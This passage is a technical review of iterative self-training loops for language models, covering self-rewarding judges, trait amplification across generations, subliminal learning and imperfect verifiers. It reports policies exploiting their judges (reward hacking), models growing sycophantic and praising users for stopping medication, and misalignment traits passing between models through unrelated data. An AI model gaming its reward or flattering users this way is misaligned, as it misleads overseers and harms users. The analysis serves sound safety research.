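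Resetting the policy to its initial weights each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights could not recover once they had exploited a judge badly, even when a later judge was better. In the third and fourth rounds, their average true score never rose above zero.

Even with the best combination, improvement slowed after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. In these experiments, the gold model supplied new and by definition correct labels every round, which a self-rewarding loop doesn't have. The results are evidence that an updated judge can keep up with a policy when it keeps receiving outside information.

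Without such labels, a developer can still train the judge as a separate skill. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own evaluations and learns from those grades. The rationale is that a judge that stops improving leads to saturated feedback and reward hacking. But because the same model does all the grading, its mistakes about what makes a good answer can carry over into how it grades evaluations.

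### Penalising disagreement between rounds

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use disagreement between successive models as a sign that labels are unreliable. Their judge does not write out scores. It uses the reward implied by DPO, with the initial model as the reference. The current model and its predecessor each rank five answers to every prompt. Let C be the average share of pairs that both put in the same order. The next model then trains on the loss

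−C · log σ(d) − (1 − C) · log σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. With C = 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling as d grows, so training always pushes the two answers further apart. With C = 0.73, the loss is lowest at d = 0.99, and a larger difference is penalised.

In the ordinary loop, disagreement was severe. With Llama 3, Models 1 and 2 put only 39 per cent of pairs in the same order, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The following table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions. Model 1 had trained only on human-written answers.

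| Model | Ordinary loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 2 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 3 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| 4 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 5 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 6 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

CREAM prevented most of the decline, though it stopped improving after Model 4. Wang, He and colleagues also prove that the ordinary loop converges. Their proof covers only the training loss, so it is consistent with a 12-point fall in accuracy.

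The method is meant to learn less from doubtful pairs, but the algorithm averages C over all prompts and applies the same value to every pair. It therefore makes training more cautious on all pairs without targeting the labels most likely to be wrong.

Successive models can also agree on judgements that are wrong. Under CREAM, agreement between successive models rose from 73 to 92 per cent, while the judge ranked at most about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. If both figures applied to the same pairs, two successive judges would both be wrong on at least 22 per cent of them.

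It is unclear why the ordinary loop declined here but kept improving for Wang, Wang and colleagues, who used a model of similar size. The choice of benchmark cannot fully explain the difference, because their model's accuracy on school maths rose slightly over four rounds, from 53.0 to 55.0 per cent. The judges' training may explain it. Wang, Wang and colleagues' first model had learned to judge from 1,871 scored examples, whereas CREAM's seed data contained only ordinary answers. When Wang, He and colleagues asked small models to score answers in writing, performance fell from the first self-labelled round.

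### How much a stronger judge contributes

Many reports of successful AI feedback involve a judge much stronger than the model in training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the gain came from that difference. In a common recipe, a model first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's preferences. The second step raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most of the base models they tested. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude filled both roles.

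The comparison favoured preference training, because the same model supplied the preferences and determined the final win rates. Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which a teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. A student trained on preferences between its own answers improves, but it seldom produces anything as good as the teacher's typical answer, so there are few answers of that quality to reinforce. Imitation trains the student directly on the teacher's answers.

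This result does not show that self-judging is useless. Each preference pair in the main experiments included one of the teacher's answers, so a student that had already imitated the teacher had little to learn from the pair, whereas a self-rewarding loop selects among the model's own answers. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

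Later comparisons have given mixed results. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate judging model that stayed frozen through all rounds. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. In experiments by Wang, He and colleagues, an external reward model raised Llama 2's average accuracy from 49.4 to 59.4 per cent in two rounds, while CREAM reached only 50.5 and the ordinary loop fell to 40.1. With the stronger Llama 3, CREAM finished slightly ahead of the external judge, at 83.4 per cent against 82.1. The external judge also had access to the correct answers to the training questions, so its advantage on Llama 2 cannot be attributed to judging skill alone.

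A weaker judge can also be useful with the right procedure. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports significant benchmark gains from preference labels made by Llama 2-Chat models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The labelling model first answers the prompt, then criticises the other answers using its own as a reference, and then chooses between them. Its own answer gives the judge something concrete to compare the others with, but the judge's mistakes in that answer also become part of the standard.

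On this evidence, a strong frozen judge is better than a weak model judging itself, and retraining the judge on fresh outside labels is better still when training continues for several rounds. The main support for letting the judge update itself without such labels is the 3 points that Yuan and colleagues measured.

### A test with new human judges

A more decisive experiment would run three versions of the loop from the same seed for at least ten rounds. In the first, Model 1 would remain the judge throughout. In the second, each new model would judge for the next. In the third, the judge would also train on fresh human labels every round. People who had supplied no training labels would score the results, and their scores would not affect when training stopped.

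Human raters would compare each new model's answers with Model 1's to show whether quality was still rising. They would also rank pairs of the current model's own answers, as the judge has to do. Later pairs will probably be harder to rank, so a judge's accuracy could fall even if its skill did not. Model 1 and the latest judge should therefore label the same pairs. Pairing answers of similar length would keep a bias toward long answers from being mistaken for good judgement.

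With 1,600 pairs per round, 80 per cent accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2 points. If three people judged each pair, they would make 48,000 judgements over ten rounds for each version of the loop. That would cost at least $48,000 at the price Lambert gives for human labels.

If the judge improves along with the model, the updated judge should outperform Model 1 on the same new pairs, and people should keep preferring the answers of the model it trains. If the judge and model share their errors, the scores the judge gives should keep rising after people's preferences have levelled off. If the updated judge does no better than Model 1, the gains in the self-rewarding loop would have come from sampling several answers and selecting among them, rather than from a better judge.

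## Whether a model's traits grow or fade over generations

Models can pass on habits as well as answers. If a model flatters its users slightly, its successor may flatter them less, more or to the same degree. Checking answers for accuracy would not show which, since a flattering reply can be as correct as a plain one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless habit that grew in deployed models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 2.75 times as common in ChatGPT's answers, and it later became even more common. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so mentions were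 about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the rest.

During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many such mentions. OpenAI suspects a loop in which rewarded answers became training examples for later models. It is unclear how much this loop contributed, because GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause.

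### Seven traits in three kinds of training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inheritance under controlled conditions in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They examined seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss".

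Each experiment began by training an initial model on a small set of model-written examples of one trait. The resulting seeded model then generated the data for the next model, which generated the data for the one after it. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, in its answers to 12 questions. If s is this score and M(j) is the model after j rounds, a trait counts as amplified when

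s(M(j)) − s(M(seed)) ≥ 15 for at least one j ≥ 4

The threshold is high enough to exclude most scoring noise, but it also excludes slow growth. A trait that gained 2 points a round would need eight rounds to reach it, and a seeded model that already scored above 85 could never reach it.

| Training in each round | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
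| Imitating chat answers | Previous model | Tested for hopelessness, with similar results to resets |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | Previous model | Strong growth in optimism and bliss, moderate in misanthropy, very little in misalignment |
| DPO | Initial model | Almost no amplification |

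Traits rarely grew under imitation, and when they did, the growth depended on tiny changes in the data. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed contained 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it had almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger samples made traits last longer but didn't make them grow. With enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 rounds, so a trait can persist through a chain of models even if it never gets stronger.

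Roe and colleagues also repeated runs in which chat training had amplified a trait. When they kept the seeded model and changed only the random choices in later rounds, the trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 runs. When they retrained the seeded model too, this happened in only 1 of 170. The 1-in-170 figure probably exaggerates how fragile growth is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40.

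The document experiments simulate, on a very small scale, what happens when model-written text enters pretraining data. They covered bliss (five of the 12 amplified cases), misalignment (two) and pessimism about NVIDIA (five). Carrying weights over from one generation to the next did not make the traits grow here either, which fits the earlier point that every model is a fixed point of pure imitation.

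In the DPO experiments, by contrast, the chosen answer in each pair always comes from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model. No judge compares them, so training always pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the newest model from the initial one. Roe and colleagues intend this to represent users who consistently prefer the latest version. Real users might enjoy a little flattery but dislike a lot of it, in which case the push towards flattery would weaken or reverse as the model became more flattering.

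### Why a constant preference compounds

The formulas for DPO help to explain why resets made such a difference. Let p(0) be the initial model and p(j−1) the model from the previous round. If chosen answers come from p(j−1) and rejected answers from p(0), the reward that best separates them is log(p(j−1)/p(0)). The best policy for round j is then

p(j) ∝ p(start) · [p(j−1)/p(0)]^(1/β)

where p(start) is the model that round j starts from, which is also its reference model. Training usually goes only a fraction η of the way to this policy. Let s(j) now stand for the rise in the log-odds of showing the trait since the initial model, and let k = η/β. Then

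- with weights carried over, s(j) = (1 + k)·s(j−1)
- with resets, s(j) = k·s(j−1)

The trait grows for any positive k if weights carry over between generations, but only for k greater than 1 if they are reset. A k greater than 1 means that a single round of training can reproduce more than the accumulated change. The following table gives the percentage of answers that show a trait, assuming that the initial model shows it in 1 per cent of answers and that seeding raises the log-odds by 1.

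| Rounds after seeding | Carried over, k = 0.5 | Resets, k = 0.5 | Resets, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 23 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 61 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.0 | 11 |

This model treats all answers with the trait as one kind and keeps k constant, but it reproduces two features of the experiments. Traits grew when weights were carried over between rounds and mostly did not when weights were reset, and scores in the early rounds were very close to the initial model's. A trait's log-odds can therefore grow steadily well before anyone would notice the trait in the answers.

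The simple model also suggests that resets fail if each round trains hard enough. Roe and colleagues found that a trait grew slightly despite resets in one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large data set in every round. However, growth stopped after the second round, and the simple model does not explain why.

### Growth usually makes answers worse

When a trait did grow, the model's answers often got worse. The most superstitiously optimistic chat model wrote little except emojis associated with luck, and some hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues describe this decline as a natural shield, because a developer would be unlikely to release such a model.

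A test for nonsense would catch the emoji model but might miss the sycophantic one. Models that became more sycophantic through chat training fell into repetitive praise but stayed fluent on the surface, and they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Under DPO with carried weights, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible next words also increased at first as the trait grew, so these models were not simply repeating one phrase. That number fell only in the runs that lost coherence.

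Roe and colleagues mostly did not find that traits grew, but they cite other work that found growth. Ze Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that political bias increased when GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own articles, and Ren and colleagues (2024) proved that biases in a model's prior must grow in an idealised form of repeated learning. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than the models Roe and colleagues used. The theorem concerns biases a model already has, while most of the Chicago traits came from a few dozen added examples. A tendency learned in pretraining could behave differently from one recently added by a small data set.

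### Fifty generations with and without resets

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two starting points over a longer period, but measured variety, not traits. In each generation, OPT-125M, a very small language model, wrote continuations of the same 1,000 passages from technical documents, and the next model trained only on those continuations. In one chain, each new model started from the original weights. In the other, it started from the previous model's weights.

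To measure variety, Gu and colleagues converted the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts into vectors of 384 numbers and calculated the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the vectors become confined to fewer directions. By generation 50 it had fallen by 151 with resets and by 1,537 with carried weights. If the fall is divided evenly among the 384 directions, the variance in each direction dropped to about two-thirds of its original value with resets and to about 2 per cent with carried weights.

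After five generations, the drop was 139 with resets and 127 with carried weights, so an experiment that ended there would have shown no advantage in resetting. The chain with resets lost little more after that, while the chain with carried weights began to deteriorate quickly around the seventh generation.

Several things limit what we can conclude from this about resets. Gu and colleagues report one run of each kind, and the measure swung widely in the chain with carried weights, from a drop of 305 at generation 35 to one of 2,192 at generation 42. The contrast is smaller on a simpler measure, the share of word pairs that were distinct, which fell from about 72 per cent to 33 per cent with resets and 25 per cent without. The final model in the chain with carried weights had also received 50 times as much training on model-written text as the final model in the chain with resets. Training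 one model for just as long on the first generation's text would show how much of the damage came from the feedback loop rather than the extra training.

### Traits that the data never mention

Removing examples of a trait from the training data may not stop a later model from inheriting it. OpenAI used this kind of filter for creature words, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a case where it would not work. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers showed an increased preference for the same animal. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or very similar weights.

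A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose both models start from weights θ, and the teacher has moved a small distance Δ from there. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small weight change on the outputs the student is learning to match. One training step to reduce the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

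Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if the outputs are only numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind. With different initial weights, the student would need a different change to produce the same outputs, and nothing guarantees that this change would also carry the trait.

The calculation gives the direction of the movement but not its size, which could be negligible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how far the effect extends. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of these matrices and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended heavily on the context used in training and testing. Roe and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments,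 so their results on visible traits need checking with full fine-tuning too.

A student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher was given. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the effect on a different trait was sometimes larger than the effect on the original one. Roe and colleagues scored each chain only for its seeded trait, so if superstitious optimism had faded while sycophancy increased, their main measure would have shown only the decay.

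Resets do not prevent subliminal transmission, because they return every model to the same initial weights, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues observed it. Switching to a separately pretrained base model would be a better defence, but the new model could still learn a trait that is visible in the text.

### Drift that neighbouring models do not reveal

Developers compare a new model with the one it replaces. If a trait score rises by 2 points each generation and the test has a 5-point margin of error, each comparison will usually show no clear change. After ten generations the score will have risen by 20 points, which the same test would easily detect in a comparison with the first model.

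High agreement between successive models can also hide large changes over many generations. In the CREAM experiments, successive models eventually ranked 92 per cent of pairs in the same order. If every generation reversed a random 8 per cent of its predecessor's rankings, the first and eleventh models would agree on only about 59 per cent of pairs, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

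*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring drift from the initial model for this reason. Its index combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), vocabulary (0.12), format (0.21) and the overall distribution of answers (0.29), and the process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. In tests on 189 coding, maths and truthfulness tasks, the index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 for each kind of task.

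In each cycle of these tests, feedback on the current answer goes into a prompt that asks for a better one, and Sahoo and colleagues call the result an improved model. They describe no step that changes the model's weights, so the experiment seems to track one model revising its answers rather than successive generations of trained models. It therefore gives little evidence about whether traits build up through training. Sahoo and colleagues also report 173 of 189 tasks as 27.5 per cent in one place and, correctly, as 91.5 per cent in another.

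Comparing later models with the first is still sound, but the choice of measure matters. An index of overall change rises even when a model replaces a bad answer with a good one, and it may hardly move when a one-word edit relabels a medicine from "unsafe" to "safe". Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the initial model is no reassurance if that model is already misaligned. Scoring specific traits avoids some of these problems, provided that the same judge scores every generation. Keeping the first model's answers would let a better judge score them later alongside new ones.

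### What resets give up

Resetting the model before each round discards useful changes along with harmful ones, so the developer must teach the new model everything from earlier rounds again. The developer can do this by pooling the data from all rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did for their judges. But if every round adds the same amount of data, ten rounds with pooling require 5.5 times as much training as ten rounds that each use only the new data. Pooling could also bring the trait back, because the old data may still contain it.

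Resetting less often would be cheaper, but the trait can grow if resets are too rare. In the simple model with k = 0.5, two rounds with carried weights followed by a reset multiply the trait's log-odds shift by 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.13, so the trait still grows. Resetting every second round multiplies the shift by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, over two rounds, so the trait fades. How often developers need to reset depends on how strongly each round trains the model, which they would have to measure.

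Resets work best for skills that an outside source, such as human labels or program tests, can teach again in every round. A quirk that survives only in the predecessor's answers has to be copied each time and tends to fade. Resets probably suited Wolf and colleagues' experiments because every round brought new correct labels. In a self-rewarding loop, useful habits may also exist only in the predecessor's answers, and resets would then weaken them along with the quirks. As another compromise, Roe and colleagues suggest keeping the weights but regularly training on a fixed, curated set of answers between rounds of DPO, though nobody has yet tested this on their traits.

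### Tracing inheritance in deployed models

Developers could learn a good deal without running a new chain of models by putting the same questions to every model they have released. One judge, checked by people, could score the answers for a wide range of traits. These should include traits that nobody expects, because there is evidence of cross-trait transfer. Twelve questions would be far too few to detect a rise from 5 to 7 per cent in how often a trait appears, but 2,000 per model would give a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

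A survey of successive models would show whether their traits had grown, but not why, since new users, new rewards and new pretraining text can all change a model's style. To separate the effect of inheritance, a developer could train several versions of the same successor for the same amount of training, with and without data from its predecessor, and starting from either the predecessor's weights or the original ones. Real users or raters should choose the preferred answers, because a rule that always favours the newest model would itself reinforce that model's traits in each generation.

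If inheritance drives the growth, removing the predecessor's data should reduce the trait even when the reward stays the same. If the reward is responsible, as it may have been for most of the goblins, the trait should return in every version trained with that reward, including those that start from the original weights. The comparison would need to run for at least ten generations, because the two chains in SIGMA were still almost level after five.

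## Whether an imperfect outside check is enough

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a retrained judge could keep up with the model it scored because every round brought new labels that were correct by definition. Real outside checks make mistakes, as when test suites miss bugs or people overlook errors in long answers. Whether a loop can still rely on such a check depends on what kind of mistakes the check makes and whether the model makes the same ones.

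### When checking is easier than answering

A programmer may need days to write a program that a computer can test in seconds. Mathematicians may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step almost at once. In calculus, finding an antiderivative can be hard, but checking a proposed one only takes a numerical comparison at a few points.

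A training loop can use this difference by generating many answers, keeping those that pass the check and training on them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a check could contribute. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the verifier, and J the average true quality of a set of answers. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

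where û_g is the verifier's score for an answer and w turns that score into a weight. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for the model's answers after each one's probability has been multiplied by its weight and rescaled. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects, the weights are 1 and 0, and the gap is the quality of the accepted answers minus the quality of all answers.

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64 per cent of accepted answers are right. The gap between that and the model's original 40 per cent is 24 points. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

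The result of the next round depends on why the verifier accepted those 18 wrong answers. If its mistakes are random, a second pass rejects most of the wrong answers, and accuracy rises from 64 to 83 per cent and then to 93. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it rejects nothing from a model that has learned to produce only accepted answers, and accuracy stays at 64 per cent.

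Song and colleagues had models with 7 to 72 billion parameters filter their own answers to school maths problems. At every model size, the gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds. It vanished after one round with a cruder check, the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". Different kinds of self-check made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three checks used separately had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and accepting only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7.

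The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model tested, even though the largest answered 41 per cent correctly. A model that has learned a wrong date has no correct date to check it against. The largest Qwen-2 model solved only 9 per cent of small sudoku puzzles, but filtering its own answers added 17 points. The rules of sudoku are simple, but a model must be able to apply them to check its answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing from filtering.

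### Checks that only look independent

An independent check must give verdicts that do not change as the model is trained, and it must not share the model's mistakes. A frozen copy of the starting model meets the first condition but not the second.

| Check | What determines the verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | A formal statement that differs from the original question |
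| Program run against tests | The program's behaviour on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Frozen copy of the model | The starting weights | Errors the model already made at the start |
| Current model with a grading prompt | Weights that training keeps changing | Errors the model makes now |
| A person | That person's knowledge and the time available | Subtle or persuasive errors |

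Even a proof checker provides an independent check only on the proof itself. If a model translates questions into formal language, it may translate one wrongly and then give a valid proof of the wrong statement, which the checker would accept. Tests written by the model have a similar weakness. If its code doesn't handle empty lists, its tests will probably omit them too.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, although the model grades its own answers. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. They trained two small pretrained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to judge whether the expression used every number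 exactly once and reached the target, and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward.

Both models ended up more accurate than they did when the reward was the average log-probability per token. Under confidence rewards, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy peaks and then falls. Under self-verification, the share of puzzles solved kept rising throughout training, even though the accuracy of the rewards dropped at around step 200, when the policy began producing answers that the grader wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50 per cent.

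That share is stronger evidence than the reward accuracy, because a grader that accepted every expression would also have a reward accuracy above 50 per cent once the model solved more than half the puzzles. The experiment compared self-verification with only one confidence reward, which tends to produce repetitive text.

The grading prompt affected whether the weaker model learned. He and colleagues tried a short checklist and a stricter prompt that told the grader to reject anything other than a valid expression and not to solve the puzzle itself. The 1.7-billion-parameter pretrained model learned only with the stricter prompt. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60 to above 80 per cent.

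Self-verification probably worked here because the prompt contained everything the grader needed. Checking 3 × 5 + 7 takes arithmetic but no further facts, so the gain came from computation, like the gains from sampling and selecting answers. The factual questions that Song and colleagues used can't be checked by calculation, so prompting the same model a second time would add little.

### Where a biased verifier leads

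A truly separate verifier can add information, but it may also be biased. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out the consequences for linear regression. The true rule is y = xᵀθ* plus noise, and the first model estimates the coefficients θ* from real data. In each later round, the current model generates new data, the verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the next model trains only on the accepted points.

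The verifier has its own version of the coefficients, θc, and accepts a point if

|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

so y must lie close to the verifier's own prediction. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias. A smaller r makes it stricter, and σc allows for noise. The loop receives only the yes-or-no verdicts.

After one round, the expected squared error has three parts. The first is noise from the finite number of generated points, which a larger sample reduces. The second is random error left over from the first estimate, which filtering shrinks by removing points far from the verifier's prediction. The third is the squared bias that filtering introduces. A round helps if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

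The simplest case is estimating one average. Suppose the first estimate comes from n₀ = 100 real measurements with standard deviation σ, so its expected squared error is 0.0100σ². The verifier accepts values within σ of its own centre, which is 0.12σ too high, and each round trains on n₁ = 1,000 accepted values. The error after one round is approximately

σ² · [m₂/n₁ + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₁²]

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mean, variance and third central moment of a standard normal distribution centred on the truth and cut off at the verifier's limits. Here m₁ is 0.085, m₂ is 0.290 and m₃ is close to zero. The three terms are 0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.0072, which add up to 0.0084. The round has removed nine-tenths of the original random error and replaced most of it with bias.

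The next table continues the calculation for three verifiers. It gives the expected squared error in thousandths of σ².

| Verifier's centre is off by | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.05σ | 10.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.12σ | 10.0 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 14.7 |

With the third verifier, a developer who stopped after one round would report an improvement, but continuing would make the model worse than the starting model. In this example, a single round helps if the verifier's bias is below about 0.13σ, but the gain lasts only if the bias is below about 0.10σ, the typical error of the first estimate. So an imperfect verifier can produce a lasting improvement if it is closer to the truth than the starting model is.

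Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate always moves towards the verifier's centre and reaches it if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast this happens. The starting model, good or bad, has no influence on the final result, so starting with a good one gives no lasting protection against a biased verifier.

The proof requires a verifier that rejects both values that are too high and values that are too low. If it rejects only values that are too low, the estimate grows without bound. Similarly, a judge that penalized answers for being too short but never for being too long might cause answers to keep getting longer.

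They also tested the idea on handwritten digits. An image generator started from 500 real images, and a verifier trained on 60,000 selected the most realistic tenth of its output in each round. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator started from, so its selections added a great deal of outside information.

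A second measure, of how well the model accounts for unseen real images, improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. The first measure kept improving because the verifier selected images for their realistic appearance. Yi and colleagues also tested news summaries, scoring each one against a reference supplied with the data. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, but this kind of verifier cannot reveal the effects of bias.

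### Using weak comparisons to repair the training data

How a loop uses an unreliable check also matters. DPO uses comparisons to change the model directly. Iterative label refinement (ILR), the method in Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, uses them to replace bad examples in the training data.

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train one model on each.
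2. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. A person or a small model compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. Preferred new answers replace old ones, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the data in most experiments. If too many qualify, those with the most confident comparisons go first.
5. A new model trains on the revised data, starting from the original pretrained weights.

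In the main experiments, a small model supplied both the flawed example answers and the unreliable comparisons used to train a larger one. The tasks were school maths, database queries, and following instructions safely. ILR beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. DPO improved little or not at all on the initial training and sometimes made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues trace DPO's difficulty to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model learn the mistakes in the comparisons, while a strong one kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the mistakes in the example answers. When the comparisons were always correct, DPO worked well with a weak penalty. ILR avoids this conflict because every round restarts from the pretrained weights, and a wrong comparison leaves one bad example in the data.

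They argue that the data improve as long as the comparisons are right more than half the time. This also requires the new answers to be good enough. Let a be the share of existing answers that are right, b the share of new ones, and q the share of correct comparisons. If these are independent and there is no limit on replacements, accuracy changes by

q · b(1 − a) − (1 − q) · a(1 − b)

With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and q = 0.6, accuracy rises by 10 points. With a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and the same q, it falls by about 5 points, and q would have to exceed 0.69 for the data to improve. If q stays fixed, new answers have to get better as the data do for the comparisons to keep raising accuracy.

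The comparisons were necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of answers without them. But a comparer with a consistent bias would probably shift the data in the direction of that bias, much as a biased verifier shifts an estimate towards the verifier's centre. The limit on replacements would slow the shift without changing its direction.

In a smaller study with human workers, the workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. A 70-billion-parameter model improved over two rounds of ILR, while with DPO it improved slowly or levelled off, depending on the penalty. Workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, either because the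 new answers were no longer clearly better or because they were harder to judge in the time allowed.

### Honesty and good judgement

No program can test for honesty. A fact-checker can establish that a statement is false, but an honest speaker can be mistaken, and a misleading answer can consist entirely of true statements. An answer's honesty depends on how it relates to what the model has learned or done, which the text alone does not reveal. Good judgement is hard to check for a different reason. Career advice, for example, may take years to prove right or wrong, and the outcome also depends partly on luck.

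Software can check parts of such targets, for example whether a cited article exists, whether the sums in a business plan add up, or whether an agent's report matches the log of its actions. These checks are worth using, but they don't test the rest of the target. If training rewards citations that exist, the model learns to cite real articles, including ones that do not support its claims.

For the rest, a person provides the outside check. Developers who let a model do most of the labelling can have people audit a random sample of the labels.

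### What 400 human labels can reveal

A small audit is good at finding large faults, such as a judge whose labels are inverted. Song and colleagues note that a small set of true labels is enough to tune how a loop uses the verifier's scores, even if those scores fall as true quality rises. If a judge is right only 20 per cent of the time, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that it will disagree with most of a sample of 20 human labels. The developer can then reverse its verdicts.

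Slow decline is much harder to see. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen comparisons in each round and agree with the judge on 90 per cent of them. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 points. Comparing two rounds that each have their own sample involves two such errors, and the margin for the difference is about 4 points. If agreement falls by 1 point a round, the change between neighbouring rounds is well inside that margin. Bringing the margin for the difference down to 1 point would take about 7,000 labels in every round.

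Two changes make better use of the same budget. First, people can label one set of pairs that both judges have ranked, since only pairs on which the judges differ affect the comparison. If successive judges differ on 8 per cent of pairs, 400 labels give a margin of error of 2.8 points. Second, a developer can fit a line through the results of several rounds. With 400 fresh labels in each of six rounds, the line estimates the change per round to within about 0.8 points, so the developer can detect a steady fall of 1 point per round. By the sixth round, however, that fall has taken agreement from 90 to 85 per cent.

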